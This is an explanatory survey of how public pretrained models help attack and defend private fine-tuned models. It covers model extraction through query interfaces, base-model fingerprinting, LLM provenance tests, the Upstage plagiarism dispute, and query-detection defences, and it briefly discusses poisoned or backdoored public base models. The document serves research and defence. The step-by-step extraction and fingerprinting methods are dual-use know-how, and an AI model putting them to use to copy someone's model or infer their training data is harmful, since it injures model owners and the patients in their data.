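# Public pretrained models and datasets as resources for attacking and defending machine learning systems

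## What is public, what is private, and what protection assumes

A pretrained model is a machine learning model that has been trained on a large, general dataset so that others can adapt it to their own tasks. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further, and many companies and universities put theirs online for free. A firm that wants an image classifier or a chatbot therefore usually downloads a public model instead of training one from scratch, trains it a little more on its own data (fine-tuning) and keeps the result private.

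This habit matters for security because the firm's private model stays close to a public model that any attacker can download. The attacker can use the public model to copy the private one or infer its training data. The firm can use it to reduce the training it has to do and to decide how much of its own model needs guarding. In *TEESlice*, a study of how to protect models that run on users' devices, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that public models can improve both attacks and defences, and they allow both sides to use them.

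### What anyone can download

Much of the public material is on Hugging Face, a company whose website stores models and datasets. For 2025, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 public datasets. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. The number of datasets has since reached a million, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report.

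The raw count overstates the variety in use. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads, as Hugging Face found in the spring. An attacker who has to guess which public model stands behind a private one probably faces a far shorter list than three million. (Downloads are a rough guide here, since automated systems inflate the figures for small models.)

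Standard datasets are the other main public resource. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose most used version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, and many public image classifiers were first trained on it. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 thumbnail images in ten classes, so experiments on it need little compute. For text, Common Crawl offers a free archive of billions of web pages, and other groups have made cleaned-up corpora from it.

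Security researchers also use these datasets in place of private data, which they could not share openly. They often fine-tune a public model on one public dataset and treat that dataset as though it were private. The results may not carry over to a company whose real data look unlike anything on the web.

Someone who downloads a popular open model usually can't look up what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it says otherwise. That usage is reasonable, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI asks for. There are exceptions outside that sample. Ai2 (2026), a research institute in Seattle, publishes training data along with its weights, and Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium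 that released weights, data and training code together.

### The public model, the private model and the difference between them

Developers fine-tune existing models mostly because it costs less than training new ones. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into pre-training, fine-tuning and inference (the stage at which people use it). Pre-training starts from random weights and usually takes weeks to months. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode general knowledge and needs only data collected for the task at hand.

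Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both describe building on public models as common practice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem (2025)* studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using family trees that link each fine-tuned model to its parent, and found sprawling lineages. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more than 113,000 derivatives by Hugging Face's spring count and over 170,000 by its autumn count, which 凤凰网 reported. These counts include only uploaded derivatives, and nobody can count the private ones.

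Fernhill, an invented company, makes software for skin clinics. It downloads ResNet-50, a public image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, trained on ImageNet. Four clinics give Fernhill 9,000 photographs of moles, which dermatologists have sorted into six diagnoses. ResNet-50's last layer turns 2,048 intermediate values into scores for 1,000 everyday categories, so Fernhill replaces it with a layer that has six outputs and 2,048 × 6 + 6 = 12,294 weights. Fernhill then trains the whole network on the photographs, which shifts the other 23.5 million weights from their public values, most of them slightly.

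Such a case involves three models. The public model, or base model, $M_{\text{pub}}$, is the version of ResNet-50 that anyone can download. The private model $M_{\text{priv}}$, which Li and colleagues call the victim model, is the classifier that Fernhill owns and wants to protect. An attacker builds the surrogate model $M_{\text{sur}}$ to imitate the private model or to prepare attacks on it.

The private model's weights are the public weights plus a change:

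$$W_{\text{priv}} = W_{\text{pub}} + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fine-tuning difference, computed weight by weight wherever the two networks have the same shape. Fernhill's new last layer has no public counterpart, so all of it counts as private.

Anyone can download $W_{\text{pub}}$, so an attacker who knows the base model can compute the private model from $\Delta$, or $\Delta$ from the private model. Whatever Fernhill's photographs contributed is in $\Delta$ and the new layer. This can help an owner, who may only need to hide something much smaller than the full model.

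How much smaller depends on the fine-tuning method. Fernhill updated every weight, so $\Delta$ covers every layer. Yang and colleagues observe that owners of large models more often update part of the model and freeze the rest. One popular method, LoRA, freezes each public weight matrix and learns two thin matrices whose product is the difference, $\Delta = BA$. A full update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. With LoRA at rank 8, where $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the owner trains 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

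### What an attacker can see and what an attacker wants

An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. White-box access also lets the attacker see the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes. Hospitals that send photographs to Fernhill's server have black-box access. Fernhill also ships the model on tablets to clinics with poor internet connections, and a clinic that can read the tablet's memory has white-box access.

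Black-box access can vary in detail: a server may return a probability for each of the six diagnoses, or only the name of the most likely one, which reveals less. Yang and colleagues define white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the architecture, the training method and the training data, and black-box access as having none of this knowledge. An attacker who has recognised ResNet-50 behind Fernhill's server fits neither definition, because they see only the server's answers but know the architecture and have a rough version of 23.5 million of the model's weights.

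Model stealing, often called extraction, means building a surrogate that performs the same task as a private model. The attacker may work from the private model's answers, its exposed weights, or both. The surrogate can be scored by task accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly, or by agreement (also called fidelity), the share on which it gives the same answer as the private model, right or wrong.

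A surrogate's accuracy doesn't determine how often it agrees with the original model. Suppose Fernhill's model is right on 900 of 1,000 test photographs and a surrogate is right on 880. The two agree on 980 photographs if the surrogate repeats all of Fernhill's mistakes and adds 20 of its own, but on only 780 if their mistakes never fall on the same photograph. Accuracy matters to somebody who wants to sell a rival product, while agreement is more useful to somebody who wants to rehearse attacks against Fernhill, because a photograph that fools the surrogate is then more likely to fool the original.

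Membership inference targets the training data instead. The attacker has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. For Fernhill, that record could be a photograph of a named person's mole, and a correct "yes" reveals that the person was a patient at one of four clinics. If half the records tested are members, guessing is right 50% of the time, so the attack's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that figure.

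Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a successful extraction can let an attacker go on to recover training data. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who does this by first stealing the weights and then using them to infer what the owner trained on.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, is the main hardware defence for models on other people's devices. It is an isolated area of a processor, or an isolated virtual machine, whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read, even if the device's owner controls the operating system. Li and colleagues assume the TEE is secure and do not consider physical attacks on the chip or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing.

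If Fernhill put its whole model inside a TEE and returned only the name of the diagnosis, the clinic would be back to black-box access. The black-box baseline is the success an attack still achieves under those conditions. It is above zero because the answers leak some information, which Li and colleagues do not try to prevent. They take the baseline as the best protection any such scheme can offer.

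### Four assumptions

Schemes for protecting a private model rest on one or more of these assumptions, and their designers do not always write them down:

1. An attacker without the weights starts from nothing.
2. The exposed part of a protected model gives an attacker no more than the model's answers do.
3. Public weights contain nothing private.
4. Nobody has tampered with the published weights.

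Black-box access looks safe when we assume that attackers start from nothing. Li and colleagues describe black-box stealing as inaccurate and say it usually takes tens of thousands of queries. In their own setting, the attacker may send fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples, which for Fernhill is fewer than 90 photographs. If the server returns only one of six diagnoses, each answer carries at most 2.6 bits of information, and 90 answers carry about 233 bits, or 29 bytes. That is too little to train an image classifier from random weights. But an attacker who begins with ResNet-50 already has a network that separates edges, textures and shapes, and needs the answers only to adapt it. Whether 90 answers are enough has to be tested by experiment. It can't be inferred from the 29 bytes alone, because most of what the surrogate needs is already in the pretrained network.

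The assumption about the exposed part comes from a compromise over speed. Running a whole model inside a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower, so designers shield the pieces they consider sensitive and leave the rest on an ordinary GPU, where the device's owner can read it. To test whether this is safe, they retrain a model from the exposed piece, as an attacker would, and find that it does about as well as the black-box baseline. These experiments only cover the attacks the designers try. An attacker who has the public model can subtract it from the exposed weights to get $\Delta$ for every exposed layer. Li and colleagues reviewed the schemes published from 2018 to 2023 and found none that had thoroughly tested its guarantee against an attacker with public models. TEESlice is designed to make the assumption true by exposing only weights that are already public.

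That design depends on the public weights being harmless. Li and colleagues write that public models usually come from public datasets and "contain no private information of the model owner". This claim covers only the owner's data, so for Fernhill it holds as long as none of its 9,000 photographs were in the base model's training data. Public weights may still hold private information about other people, because a public dataset can contain personal details that the people concerned never meant to publish. This matters beyond secure hardware, since some training methods that offer differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result) apply the limit only to the fine-tuning data and treat the public weights as free of risk. Even the claim about the owner's data is hard to check, because most publishers don't release a list of their training data.

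A base model that contains no private data can still be dangerous to build on if someone has tampered with it. Wang and Luan cite work showing that poisoning, where an attacker slips malicious samples into a model's training data, can make the model much more vulnerable to membership inference. An attacker could publish a poisoned model and wait for owners like Fernhill to fine-tune it on real patients' data. Tampering does not always help the attacker, though. Wang and Luan also cite a case in which planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) made later extraction less effective. Fernhill can compare checksums to confirm that it downloaded the same file the publisher uploaded, which rules out tampering in transit but not tampering by the publisher.

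## Finding out which public model a private model was built from

An attacker who learns that Fernhill started from ResNet-50 only has to work out the new last layer and how fine-tuning changed the other weights. Those changes tend to be small. Al Rafi, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined 70 pretrained and 170 fine-tuned models in *Decepticon*, nearly all of them transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Almost half of a fine-tuned model's weights typically lay within 0.002 of their public values, and the gap to a different base model of the same shape was at least 20 times as large. Some layers could be replaced with their public versions with little loss of accuracy. In a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early public language model from Google, restoring the public weights in the first two layers lowered accuracy only from 80.1% to 79.1%.

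Many attacks begin by identifying the public model that a private model was built from. This knowledge makes it easier to copy the private model through its answers and to find inputs that fool it.

### Pairs of images that only one base model confuses

In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) identified the public models underlying image classifiers that return only their top label. Their attacker has none of the private training data but has a list of candidate public models and some public photographs.

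The early layers of such a classifier turn an image into a list of features, and a last part, which the owner trains, turns the features into a label. If two images produce the same features, the last part has to give them the same label, whatever the labels mean. So the attacker takes a photograph $x$ and a candidate's feature layers $F$, and searches for a second image $x'$ with nearly the same features:

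$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) \rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{x} \in [0, 255]$$

The search starts from a plain grey image and adjusts the pixels over 30,000 steps. The result mostly looks like noise to a person. A network with different weights will usually compute quite different features for it, so that network is less likely to give the two images the same label.

The attacker sends both images to the private model and repeats this with many pairs for every candidate. The attacker then picks the candidate with the highest share of pairs that get matching labels. If no candidate's share reaches a threshold, the attacker concludes that the base is not on the list. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 30%, or at 1.5 divided by the number of classes if that is higher. For Fernhill's six diagnoses, 1.5/6 is 25%, so 30% applies. The attacker can make the pairs offline and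 reuse them against any other private model.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 126 classifiers built from seven public models, all with the public layers frozen. They started either from real photographs or from random noise:

| Pairs per candidate | Total queries | Correct, from photographs | Correct, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 of 126 | 25 of 126 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 of 126 | 64 of 126 |
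| 50 | 700 | 126 of 126 | 79 of 126 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 of 126 | 82 of 126 |

For these classifiers, an attacker without the weights could obtain everything except the last part of the network with 700 queries.

The attack's perfect score depends on the true base being among the candidates. Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on 18 classifiers built on a public model that was not a candidate, and on 36 trained from scratch. The correct response for all 54 was "no answer", which the attack gave for 13 of the first group and 31 of the second. It wrongly named a candidate as the base for the other ten, nearly one in five.

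Classifiers with few labels are harder to trace to a public model, because labels often match by chance. Pairs made for VGG19 matched 66% to 86% of the time on three cat-or-dog classifiers built from the related model VGG16. They matched only 4% to 13% of the time when the VGG16-based classifiers had 100 classes.

Owners can also weaken the fingerprint unintentionally. When they had dropped the last two blocks of public layers and the attacker had to work out how many remained, the success rate fell to 83 of 126. Fine-tuning more of the public layers generally lowered the success rate too. The true base stood out less clearly in networks with batch normalisation, whose running averages shift to fit the new data. ResNet-50 has batch normalisation and Fernhill retrained every layer, so I don't expect the success rate of 126 out of 126 to apply to Fernhill.

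Another problem arises when a private model puts nearly every odd-looking image into one class, because almost all pairs then match, whichever candidate they came from. Chen and colleagues therefore discard matches on the most common label and accept a verdict only if at least $\lceil \log_2(1/0.01) \rceil = 7$ other matches remain. With noise as the starting images, 41 of the 126 verdicts met this requirement, and all 41 were correct. However, the rule only guards against a model that assigns labels at random, which is a weaker guarantee than ruling out a different base model. The published results for the rule cover only private models whose base was among the candidates.

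The owner of a private model can make it harder to identify the public model it was built from. On a set of CIFAR-10 classifiers, cropping each incoming image to 85% of its area and enlarging it again cut correct identifications from 21 of 21 to 13, but average accuracy dropped from 77.5% to 72.3%. Retraining the whole network to make its features less like those of the public models cut correct identifications to 7 and raised accuracy to 79.1%, but required extra training.

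### Identifying language models by their timing

Chen and colleagues worked only with images, though they expected the approach to extend to language. For transformers, Al Rafi and colleagues instead timed the kernels, the small programs that a graphics processor runs while a model computes an answer. They plotted the timings as pictures and trained a small image classifier to identify the base model, which it did correctly 90.78% of the time. When two candidates had similar timings, they proposed using test questions to tell them apart. For instance, RoBERTa handled words such as "selfies" that BERT got wrong.

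This takes more than black-box access, because the attacker has to get the timings from electromagnetic emissions or by probing the connections to the graphics processor. The timings also reflect the software as much as the model. BERT models from different publishers had clearly different patterns despite sharing an architecture, while one publisher's models looked alike after fine-tuning for different tasks. An owner could therefore probably prevent a match by moving the model to other software. The 90.78% figure may also be too high, because the 1,787 pictures covered only 240 models, so many test pictures probably came from models that were also in the training data.

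### Testing whether someone else's model derives from one's own

A model's owner can use the same inheritance to show that a rival has fine-tuned the model and presented it as new work. Chen and colleagues suggest using fingerprints for this and for tracing services built on a public model with a known backdoor. Tracing these services is harder because a backdoored model is usually a slightly altered copy of a clean one. Choosing among six candidates, they identified the right base for 19 of 27 private models with a backdoored base and for 15 of 27 with a clean one.

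*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for language models that needs only their outputs. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect and the alleged parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token (a word or part of a word). A high count alone is weak evidence that one was built from the other, since two pretrained models in one of the paper's collections agreed on 64% of random prompts. So the tester also measures how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models, public models that are clearly not its ancestors. The null hypothesis for each control is that the suspect agrees with the alleged parent no more often than with that control.

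Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and with the closest control on 1,050 (35%). The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.35}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.625 / 3000}} = 4.0$$

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 3 times in 100,000. Testing against ten controls gives ten chances of a false positive, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05. They count the suspect as derived only if it passes against every control.

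They tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, one with 100 derived models and one with 383. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the test's accusations were right (precision), and it caught 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall).

The 0.05 limit does not prevent this, because it covers only bad luck in the choice of prompts. Models trained on similar data do resemble each other, and with enough prompts the test will detect this. In the example above, a gap of one percentage point would be far from significant at 3,000 prompts, but at 50,000 it would give $z = 3.3$. Nikolić and colleagues saw the same effect in the larger collection, where going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%.

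The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and under 10% in the more varied one. If all the controls are general chatbots, a medical model will look misleadingly close to another medical model. Precision was close to 100% when the tester named one suspected parent in advance, which is how most real accusations work. These figures don't cover a rival who alters the model's answers to escape detection.

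A suspect model may also have several ancestors. The test in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of public models designed to include every ancestor with at least a chosen probability.

### Comparing weights instead of answers

The similarity of two models' answers can be a poor guide to whether one was built from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that the output probabilities of CodeLlama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were. Their tests avoid this problem when both models' weights are public.

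The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's answers unchanged, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce either order. So if two models are independent, their units should match no better in the original order than after a shuffle. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so unit 517 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 517 of its parent. Zhu and colleagues compare the match in the original order with the matches from, say, 99 shuffled copies of one of the models. If the original order matches better than all 99, the p-value is 0.01. The false-alarm rate comes from shuffling the model itself, so it does not depend on choosing good unrelated models for comparison.

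A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks how closely the pairing matches the original order. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of public models with the same architecture. One of the related models had been trained further, using 37.5% of Llama 2's original training budget. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2.

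A copier could shuffle a model's hidden units after fine-tuning to disguise where it came from. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this case. In many language models, two weight matrices feed the same hidden units, and a shuffle that preserves the model's answers should have to reorder both matrices in the same way. The test matches the two models' units once through each matrix and checks whether the matchings agree. It has no exact guarantee, so the researchers calibrated it on unrelated models. Over 141 independent pairs, the results spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, while those for related pairs were almost zero. When they trained two models on the same data from different random weights, one of four results was 0.027. That would count as evidence of copying at the usual 0.05 limit, so an accuser should look for a far smaller number.

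"Independent" here means only that the two models started from different random weights. A model trained entirely on another's answers would pass as independent.

### The accusation against Upstage

In a South Korean dispute over a model's origin, the accuser left out the controls. On 30 December 2025 the startup Upstage released Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government programme to fund domestic AI models. Within two days the chief executive of another company, Sionic AI, claimed that it appeared to be a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to 동아일보's *위기에 더욱 빛난 ‘업스테이지’, 표절 의혹의 전말과 시사점에 대하여* (2026), his main evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models' layer-normalisation weights. He expected about 0.38 for independent models.

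These weights start at 1 and stay near it. If two unrelated lists of numbers scatter around the same positive average with relative standard deviation $s$, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1+s^2)$, so a scatter of 10.5% gives 0.989. Upstage replied that comparisons with other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, also came out at about 99%. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, said that the sensible measure was Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average first. By that measure the similarity was close to zero.

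The accuser used the wrong baseline. According to ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'*, his report compared the match between Solar and GLM with the match between different layers inside a single model. He would have found the mistake by also comparing the same layers in a third company's model.

He also pointed to a special case in Solar's code for a layer that exists only in GLM, and to a Zhipu copyright notice that appeared in Solar's licence file after the dispute began. Upstage said the code was ordinary compatibility work and the notice was a legal tidy-up. The accuser later deleted his report and, as 이 reported in *업스테이지, 中 모델 표절 논란에 정면반박…"처음부터 설계*, made the narrower claim that Solar had reused most of GLM's training code without saying so. Upstage answered that it could not have reused that code because outsiders have no access to it. The accuser also argued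 that relying on Chinese code and designs was at odds with a national AI programme, even if nobody had copied any weights. That is a fair policy question, but provenance tests can't settle it.

The programme required entrants to build their models from scratch, and ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] 업스테이지 中 모델 도용 논란 가열…'국대 AI' 검증 기준 시험대* reported that Upstage would be first in line for elimination if the original charge proved true. On 2 January 2026 the company held a public session and showed its training checkpoints and loss curves, which developers normally keep private. Upstage stayed in the programme. By late October it was in the third round, and the number of servers training Solar had doubled to 120, according to an interview by 김 (2026), in *[AI리더스] 래블업, 업스테이지 '솔라' 규모 확대 뒷받침…"비결은 복구 자동화*.

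## Copying a fine-tuned model through its query interface

Every answer from Fernhill's server reveals a little about what fine-tuning added to the public model. An attacker can collect these answers and train a surrogate model on them.

### The steps of the attack

1. The attacker downloads a public model and gives it a new last layer, with one output for each of the private model's classes. It need not be the model the owner started from.
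2. The attacker gathers public images to use as queries. The images need no labels.
3. The attacker sends each image to the private model and records the answer.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate to give the same answers to the same images.

Training minimises the average mismatch between the two models' answers to the $m$ queries:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c(x_i)\,\log q_c(x_i;\theta)$$

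Here $p_c(x_i)$ is the private model's probability for class $c$ on image $x_i$, $q_c(x_i;\theta)$ is the surrogate's, and $\theta$ is the surrogate's weights. If the server returns only a label $y_i$, then $p_c$ is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, and each image contributes $-\log q_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$ to the loss. If the surrogate gives the returned diagnosis a probability of 0.5, the loss on that image is 0.69. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11.

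Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz showed in 2019 that an attacker can copy large image classifiers by querying them, and named the attack Knockoff Nets. The attacker doesn't know the private model's task and sends the model images from general public collections. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack on five models fine-tuned from ResNet-34, a smaller relative of Fernhill's base. They sent each model 100,000 ImageNet photographs, received the full class probabilities and trained a copy that also started from ResNet-34.

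| Private model's task | Classes | Private model's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The original experiments had given similar results for birds, where the copy reached 68.0% against the private model's 76.5%.

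The eye-disease model is the closest of the five to Fernhill's, and the attack copied it worst. ImageNet's lack of categories for the stages of eye disease doesn't explain this on its own. ImageNet has none of the 43 traffic-sign classes either, and the traffic-sign copy was nearly as good as the original. The choice of queries still matters in general. When Atli and colleagues sent retina scans to the other four models instead of ImageNet photographs, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9%.

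Owners can also withhold the probabilities and return only the top label. In a separate test, this cut the bird copy's accuracy from 54.8% to 18.0%, but the eye-disease copy only fell from 59.3% to 54.7%. Atli and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a single label leaves out much more when there are 200 classes than when there are five. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit that explanation well, because it has only ten classes and its copy still dropped from 71.1% to 53.6%. Fernhill has six diagnoses, so it probably shouldn't expect much protection from hiding the probabilities.

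### What a shared base contributes

Atli and colleagues also attacked two small networks trained from random weights. The copy of the traffic-sign network reached 54.5%, against 91.5% for the original, and the copy of the CIFAR-10 network reached 61.4%, against 84.5%. Copies of the ResNet-34 versions did far better, even when the attacker started from a different public model, VGG16 (90.1% and 82.9%). This suggests that private models are easier to copy when they start from public weights, though the small networks also differed in architecture and training method.

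In *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied services fine-tuned from BERT by sending them nonsensical text as queries. The copy could not have learned English from such queries, but it also started from a pretrained language model, so it only had to learn the task from the answers. Later work often assumes that the attacker knows which base model the service was built on. *Last One Standing* (2023), which tests the copying of language models adapted from GPT-2 or LLaMA, makes this assumption on the grounds that different base models perform in recognisably different ways.

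In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj, Varma and Arora (2024) asked whether a private image classifier is easier to steal when it is built on a stronger public model. They compared four ResNets, pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, with three Vision Transformers (ViTs), pretrained on 14 million from a larger version of ImageNet. ViTs are image models that use the transformer architecture. Raj and colleagues class them as foundation models, which are large models whose general training suits them to many tasks. The largest ViT, ViT-L/16, has 303 million weights.

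They fine-tuned these models on three public datasets that stood in for private data. The attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs, saw only the top label for each, and trained just the last layer of a ViT-L/16. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Base of the private model | Accuracy, owner trained last layer only | Agreement with copy | Accuracy, owner trained all layers | Agreement with copy |
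|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 96.54% | 90.89% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 71.56% | 97.62% | 93.80% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.28% | not reported | not reported |

In the main comparison, agreement was 94.28% for the ViT-L/16 model and 73.20% for the ResNet-18 model. The gap was about as wide on Indoor-67, a dataset of 67 kinds of room (60.52% against 40.22%), and somewhat narrower on Caltech-256 (62.94% against 46.23%).

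Raj and colleagues attribute this to a strong base already separating the classes before any fine-tuning, which leaves little for the last layer to do. Plots of the models' internal features support this, with CIFAR-10's classes forming much tighter clusters in the larger ViTs than in the ResNets. The attacker has the same base, and therefore the same clusters, and needs the fine-tuned model's answers only to find out which label goes with which cluster. In the 94.28% case, only the last layer was private. ViT-L/16 turns an image into 1,024 features, so a last layer with ten outputs has 1,024 × 10 + 10 = 10,250 parameters.

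Agreement depends heavily on accuracy, which weakens this comparison. The private ResNet-18 model was right on 80.74% of the test images and its copy on 82.97%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8074 × 0.8297 = 67.0% of the images. The same calculation for ViT-L/16 and its copy gives 0.9761 × 0.9453 = 92.3%. Independent mistakes would therefore produce a gap of about 25 points between the two pairs, and the measured gap was 21. The attacker got a better classifier in the ViT case, but the figures don't show that the private ViT's peculiarities were easier to copy.

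When owners trained every layer, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 96.54% and its agreement to 90.89%, which nearly closed the gap. On Caltech-256, the copy agreed less often with the ViT-B/16 model (56.98%) than with the ResNet-101 model (61.67%). Raj and colleagues still conclude that ViTs are easier to steal in this setting, but the pattern holds clearly only on Indoor-67. Fernhill trained all of ResNet-50's layers, so these figures are the relevant ones for it.

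The two families also differed in the amount of pretraining data, so it is hard to say why their results differed. DINO, a ViT-B/16 pretrained without labels on the same 1.2 million photographs as the ResNets, reached 57.91% agreement on Indoor-67 when the private model and the copy shared it as a base. The four ResNets reached 40% to 45% under the same conditions, so more pretraining data can't be the whole reason. Small differences between these figures mean little, since two runs that both paired ViT-L/16 with itself gave 60.52% and 58.51% on Indoor-67.

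An attacker can sometimes make a closer copy by starting from a stronger public model than from the one the target was fine-tuned from. Against the ResNet-18 classifier for Caltech-256, a copy that started from ResNet-18 reached 25.27% agreement, while one that started from ViT-L/16 reached 46.23%. On Indoor-67, the matching base did slightly better, 41.94% to 40.22%. Fingerprinting the base, as in the previous section, may therefore matter less for copying a model than for other attacks.

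Some services run encoders, models that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and sell the embeddings for customers to use in their own software. *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2023) names Cohere, OpenAI and Clarifai as sellers. An attacker can train a surrogate encoder to return nearly the same embedding for each query, for example by minimising the squared distance between the two embeddings. A list of a thousand numbers reveals far more per query than one label out of six, and Raj and colleagues consider such services highly vulnerable for that reason.

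### Comparing one attack with another

A ViT-L/16 copy of a fully fine-tuned ResNet-34 reached 94.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels. Atli and colleagues' copy of a ResNet-34 model had reached 88.2% with 100,000 full probability lists. The private models were trained differently and had different accuracies, so this comparison can't show whether better public models cut the number of queries needed by a factor of twenty. That would require a test that changes only the attacker's starting model.

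Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found this problem throughout the field. They sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by what the attacker knows: the kind of data available for queries, how detailed the model's answers are, and whether the copy has the private model's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks with the same combination can be compared fairly. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

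Many papers don't report whether the copy also started from pretrained weights, so readers can't tell how much of its accuracy came from the private model's answers and how much from what the attacker had downloaded. The reported number of queries is also a poor guide to cost, because most papers give the maximum they allowed rather than the number the attack needed. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge current theoretical frameworks insufficient to establish how much an attacker could extract under given limits.

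### Detecting the attacker's queries

Fernhill's customers send photographs of moles. An attacker who uses ImageNet sends dogs, lorries and teapots, and an owner can look for the difference.

Atli and colleagues built a filter to detect an attacker's queries. They took a public pretrained ResNet-101, replaced its last layer, and trained that layer to separate the owner's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. For four of their five tasks, the filter caught 93% to 99% of the attacker's queries and let through the same share of ordinary ones. On the fifth, Caltech-256, 42% of whose classes are also in ImageNet, it caught only 63% of the attacker's queries and wrongly stopped 44% of the ordinary ones.

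Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, object that this filter learns from the same kind of images that the attacker later sends, and no owner can count on that match. Atli and colleagues had already partly answered this objection by testing the filter on a second collection, OpenImages, and getting almost the same results. But OpenImages is also a broad collection of everyday photographs, so the test provides little evidence about more specialised queries.

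HODA avoids the problem by training only on normal images, and it assesses a user's queries together instead of one at a time. The owner saves copies of the model at, for example, 11 points during training. HODA runs each query through all 11 copies, and the query's hardness is the point from which the predicted label no longer changes. The label for a typical customer's photograph stops changing early because the photograph resembles the training data, while the label for an unrelated image tends to stop changing late. After 100 queries, HODA compares the distribution of the user's hardness values with the normal distribution of hardness values, and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

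With 11 saved models and 100 queries per user, HODA detected every simulated attacker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, across four kinds of attack, and falsely flagged 0.02% of ordinary users. It also detected every attacker on Caltech-256, where the private model had started from public weights and the single-query filter had failed. HODA combines the weak evidence from each of the 100 queries, but it requires 11 predictions per query instead of one.

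*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the private model's internal values to detect copying. It measures how far a query's values, at five layers, lie from those of typical training images in the predicted class. A small classifier uses these distances to label each query as benign or part of an attack, and the detector averages the classifier's outputs over a batch. One of the four test models diagnoses skin cancer from photographs and, like Fernhill's, has the ResNet-50 architecture. On this model, with batches of 50 queries, the detector caught 88.7% of Knockoff Nets batches and raised no false alarms.

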